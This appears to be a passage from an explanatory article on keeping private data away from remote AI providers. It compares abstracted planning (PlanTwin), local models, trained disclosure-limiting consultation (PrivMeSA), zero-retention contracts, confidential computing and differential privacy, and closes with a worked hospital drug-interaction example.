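artifact_1: code file, authentication module, recent
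artifact_2: code file, payment module, recent
artifact_3: secret container, high sensitivity
artifact_1 depends on artifact_3
```

The model replies with a plan to audit the first two files, compare the findings and write an anonymous summary. A local gatekeeper checks that each step is allowed and runs it on the real files. It then converts the results to the same abstract form before the remote model receives them.

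Yu and colleagues tested PlanTwin on 60 invented tasks. They used F1 to score the operations in each plan against those the task required.

| Remote model | Full access | Redaction with regexes | PlanTwin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.5 | 0.84 | 0.89 | 0.81 |
| GLM 5 | 0.83 | 0.86 | 0.81 |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 0.80 | 0.79 | 0.79 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.83 | 0.86 | 0.69 |

With PlanTwin, none of the planted secrets reached the remote model. Redaction left 16.5% of them in the text overall, and 88% of those in the coding tasks, though a redactor that used more than regexes would probably have done better.

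Compared with full access, PlanTwin lowered plan quality by 4% with Kimi and 17% with Gemini. The paper's abstract gives a loss of usefulness below 2.2%, which comes from comparing versions of PlanTwin with one another. The scores cover only the choice of steps. Since the remote model never reads the code, local tools have to find the security flaws, and the researchers did not measure how well those tools would do it.

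An abstract description can still reveal which file it describes. A simulated attacker given every field of a description and 15 candidate files picked the right file 94.1% of the time. PlanTwin's defence is a disclosure budget. Each field counts for a set amount, such as 0.5 for a file's type and 3 for a link to another file, and the gatekeeper stops revealing fields once a file reaches its limit. Yu and colleagues don't report testing the attack with the budget in force, so its effect on identification is unknown. They found that cutting the budget to a quarter reduced plan quality from 0.80 to 0.51.

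### Running the model inside the organisation

If an organisation runs the whole agent on its own machines, no outside provider receives its prompts. Forlini (2026), in *While OpenAI and Anthropic battle over data privacy*, reports that more companies are looking to open models because they want guaranteed control of their data.

An organisation that runs its model locally has to pay for the hardware and usually has to accept a weaker model. On PlanTwin's tasks, the best local model scored 0.57, well below every remote model. But the local models had at most 9 billion parameters, and an organisation that could run a much larger open model would lose less performance.

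Running the model locally does not stop an agent from repeating private details to the wrong person. The agent's logs also hold the original text, and any web search it makes still goes to an outside server.

### Consulting remote specialists

*PrivMeSA*, from September 2026, describes a compromise for hospitals. A small local model, Gemma 4 12B in the main test, reads the patient's record and can send questions to a stronger remote model. For each recorded emergency visit, the local model predicts whether the patient will go home, the main diagnosis and, for admitted patients, whether the hospital will record a procedure.

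Three copies of the remote model, GPT-5.6 Luna, act as specialists. They cannot read the record but can ask for more information, including the patient's job or household. Before a question leaves the hospital, software searches a local collection of lessons from earlier consultations, which may already contain the answer. The researchers trained the local model with rewards for correct predictions and for revealing little over the whole visit.

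The records were already de-identified, so the researchers added an invented name, occupation, employer, address and next of kin to each one. They counted a disclosure if a distinctive part of any of these, such as a surname or street name, appeared in a message to a specialist. An occupation counted only if its full title appeared, so "drives the school bus" would not count as disclosing "bus driver".

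For the re-identification test, another model read the messages and extracted facts such as age, sex, vital signs and the patient's complaint. Software counted how many of the 205,504 patients in the hospital's emergency database matched those facts. If ten or fewer matched, the patient was considered re-identifiable. For patients with several visits, the software counted only people who matched every visit. For example, 4,000 people might match the first visit and 3,000 the second, but only eight might match both.

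| System | Average accuracy | Visits disclosing a personal detail | Patients re-identifiable across visits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local model alone | 49% | Nothing sent | Nothing sent |
| Local model alone, after training | 56% | Nothing sent | Nothing sent |
| Untrained local model consulting specialists | 56% | 94.3% | 92% |
| PAPILLON, which rewrites each message | 53% | 21.2% | 8% |
| PrivMeSA | 59% | 0.9% | 0% |
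| Remote model with the full record | 62% | Full record sent | Full record sent |

The untrained model disclosed personal details in almost every visit, even though its instructions prohibited it. In one visit, its messages about an 81-year-old woman matched two patients. PrivMeSA described her as an older adult and withheld her work history, and its messages matched 22,799 patients.

Most of this improvement comes from training, since the same design without training disclosed details in 90.3% of visits. The protection may not extend to questions unlike those in training. A version trained with specialists who never asked for personal information disclosed details in 80.8% of visits once the specialists did ask.

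The zero in the last column comes from 100 patients, so by the rule of three the true rate could be as high as 3%. The attacker could match only facts in the emergency database, so the test would probably miss the risk from a message describing an accident that had been in the local news. Consulting the specialists raised average accuracy by only three points over the trained local model. The gain was larger for diagnosis, from 31% to 38%, but a hospital might reasonably decide that the gain on other tasks does not justify sending anything out.

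### Contracts on retention and training

A contract can limit what a provider does with text after receiving it, without making the model's answers worse. In *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026), OpenAI promises eligible customers that it won't keep their prompts or responses after processing a request. Its staff cannot review them, and it doesn't train on them unless the customer opts in. OpenAI makes an exception for images that may show child sexual abuse, because the law requires it to report them.

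Anthropic has relaxed the 30-day retention rule it introduced in June for its most capable models. Willing (2026) reported in *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* that eligible customers could use Fable 5.1 with zero retention from September, while Anthropic prepared a system that keeps monitoring data in the customer's own cloud storage. Bonifacic (2026) reported in *Anthropic softens its data retention policy for Mythos and Fable model use* that enterprise customers could keep prompts and responses on their own servers by late November. Thirty days is still the default for these models.

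A customer who wants zero retention may have to give up features that agents use. Under the June 2026 version of Anthropic's *API and data retention*, zero retention did not cover uploaded files, which Anthropic kept until the customer deleted them, or its code-execution service, which kept data for up to 30 days. Anthropic could keep flagged sessions for up to two years, even under a zero-retention agreement. For customers with a health-data agreement, Anthropic's software rejected any request that used an uncovered feature, which is safer than relying on developers to remember which features are covered.

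Customers usually can't check whether a provider has deleted their text. The security company Dragos tested this by sending AI services nearly two million prompts, each containing a unique bait secret, such as a link or an Amazon key. *Dragos Canary Study* (McDaniel, 2026) reports that at least three providers had suffered breaches they did not know about. One AI lab retrieved links from about two-thirds of the prompts marked for zero retention. Automated visitors typically returned to the links two or three days after a request, so someone must have kept the text at least that long.

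Many of these prompts passed through routers, services that forward each request to one of several model sellers. A customer's agreement with the router may not bind the company that receives the forwarded request. A direct contract with one provider avoids most of that risk, so the Dragos results are a poor guide to how well such contracts work. McDaniel's employer, GitGuardian, sells software that blocks secrets before they reach a model.

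### Hardware-isolated computing

Some processors can run a model in a trusted execution environment, an isolated area whose memory the hardware encrypts, so the machine's operator cannot read the prompts. Before sending anything, the customer's software checks an attestation, a signed statement of which hardware and software are running.

The slowdown from confidential computing can be small. Chrapek and Copik (2025), in *Confidential LLM Inference*, measured a 4–8% loss of throughput on NVIDIA's H100 chips. On the newer B200, Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, measured a loss of 1–3% with careful configuration but 30–40% with standard settings. Asad and Grunseid work for Confidential.ai, a confidential computing vendor.

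Isolation works less well against someone with physical access to the machine, such as a dishonest data-centre employee. *TEE Anchor* (2026) describes two attacks from 2025 that place a small device between a memory module and its slot. The hardware always encrypts the same data at the same address in the same way, so one of the attacks can extract secrets by watching for repeated patterns. A fix would require new hardware, which is unlikely to arrive soon, according to the paper.

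Isolation also doesn't affect what the agent does with the data. If the agent emails a patient's diagnosis to the wrong person, the email leaves the isolated area like any other output.

### Adding noise to a prompt

Differential privacy protects data by adding random noise, with a mathematical limit on how much the result can reveal. For any two inputs that differ only in the protected part, the probability of each output can differ by at most a factor of e^ε. A smaller ε, called the privacy budget, gives more protection. At ε = 0.1 the factor is about 1.1, so the output reveals very little about which input produced it. This works well for statistics about many people, because enough noise to hide one person barely changes the average, but a single prompt has no other people's data to average with. Under the strict version of the rule, a question about a broken leg would have to produce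 almost the same range of outputs as one about a heart attack, and the model could not give a useful answer to either.

Developers can choose a larger budget, but the guarantee soon becomes meaningless. If software adds noise to each of 200 words with ε = 1, the limit for the whole text is a factor of e²⁰⁰. *Leveraging Semantic Triples for Private Document Generation with Local Differential Privacy Guarantees* (2025) describes this weakness in earlier methods and loosens the definition to get more useful text. *LLMs as Linguistic Chameleons* (2026) notes that many methods keep to tasks that need little detail, such as judging whether a review is positive. *Protecting User Prompts Via Character-Level Differential Privacy* (2026) reports better results from altering individual characters in emails and clinical notes. A model could restore many ordinary words from context, but it recovered sensitive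 details about as rarely as random words. But a drug dose may be just as hard to restore, and an agent would need it.

### One hospital task, three ways

Suppose a hospital asks an agent whether a new drug is safe to take with a patient's current ones. The patient has 20 notes like those from Houston, each with 55 sensitive details, and the redactor finds 96% of those details, an optimistic rate for software the hospital runs itself. The hospital could instead send only the patient's age, current drugs, allergies and latest kidney test. Suppose those fields contain ten sensitive details, mostly dates and prescribers' names.

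| | Redaction alone | Local model alone | Narrow access and redaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitive details in the source text | 1,100 | 1,100 | 10 |
| Average number reaching the provider | 44 | 0 | 0.4 |
| Chance that at least one reaches the provider | Almost 100% | 0% | 34% |
| Average number in the hospital's own agent logs | 44 | 1,100 | 0.4 |
| Medical information reaching the provider | Everything in the notes | None | Four fields |

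The percentages assume that the redactor's misses are independent. With redaction alone, the provider also receives a medical history that could identify the patient even if the redactor missed nothing. Sending only four fields reveals much less, though a drug that few local people take could still identify someone.

The local model is the best protection against the provider, but it leaves every detail in the hospital's logs, and a weaker model may overlook a dangerous combination of drugs. With narrow access, the agent won't see a bad reaction that a doctor recorded in a note but nobody added to the allergy list. The hospital could reduce that risk by having a local model search the notes for reactions and add any it finds to the list.

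The redactor would need 99.9% recall to reduce the 34% to 1%, or 99.999% if the agent read all 20 notes. It would be easier to leave out the prescribers' names and exact dates, which the agent doesn't need for this question.
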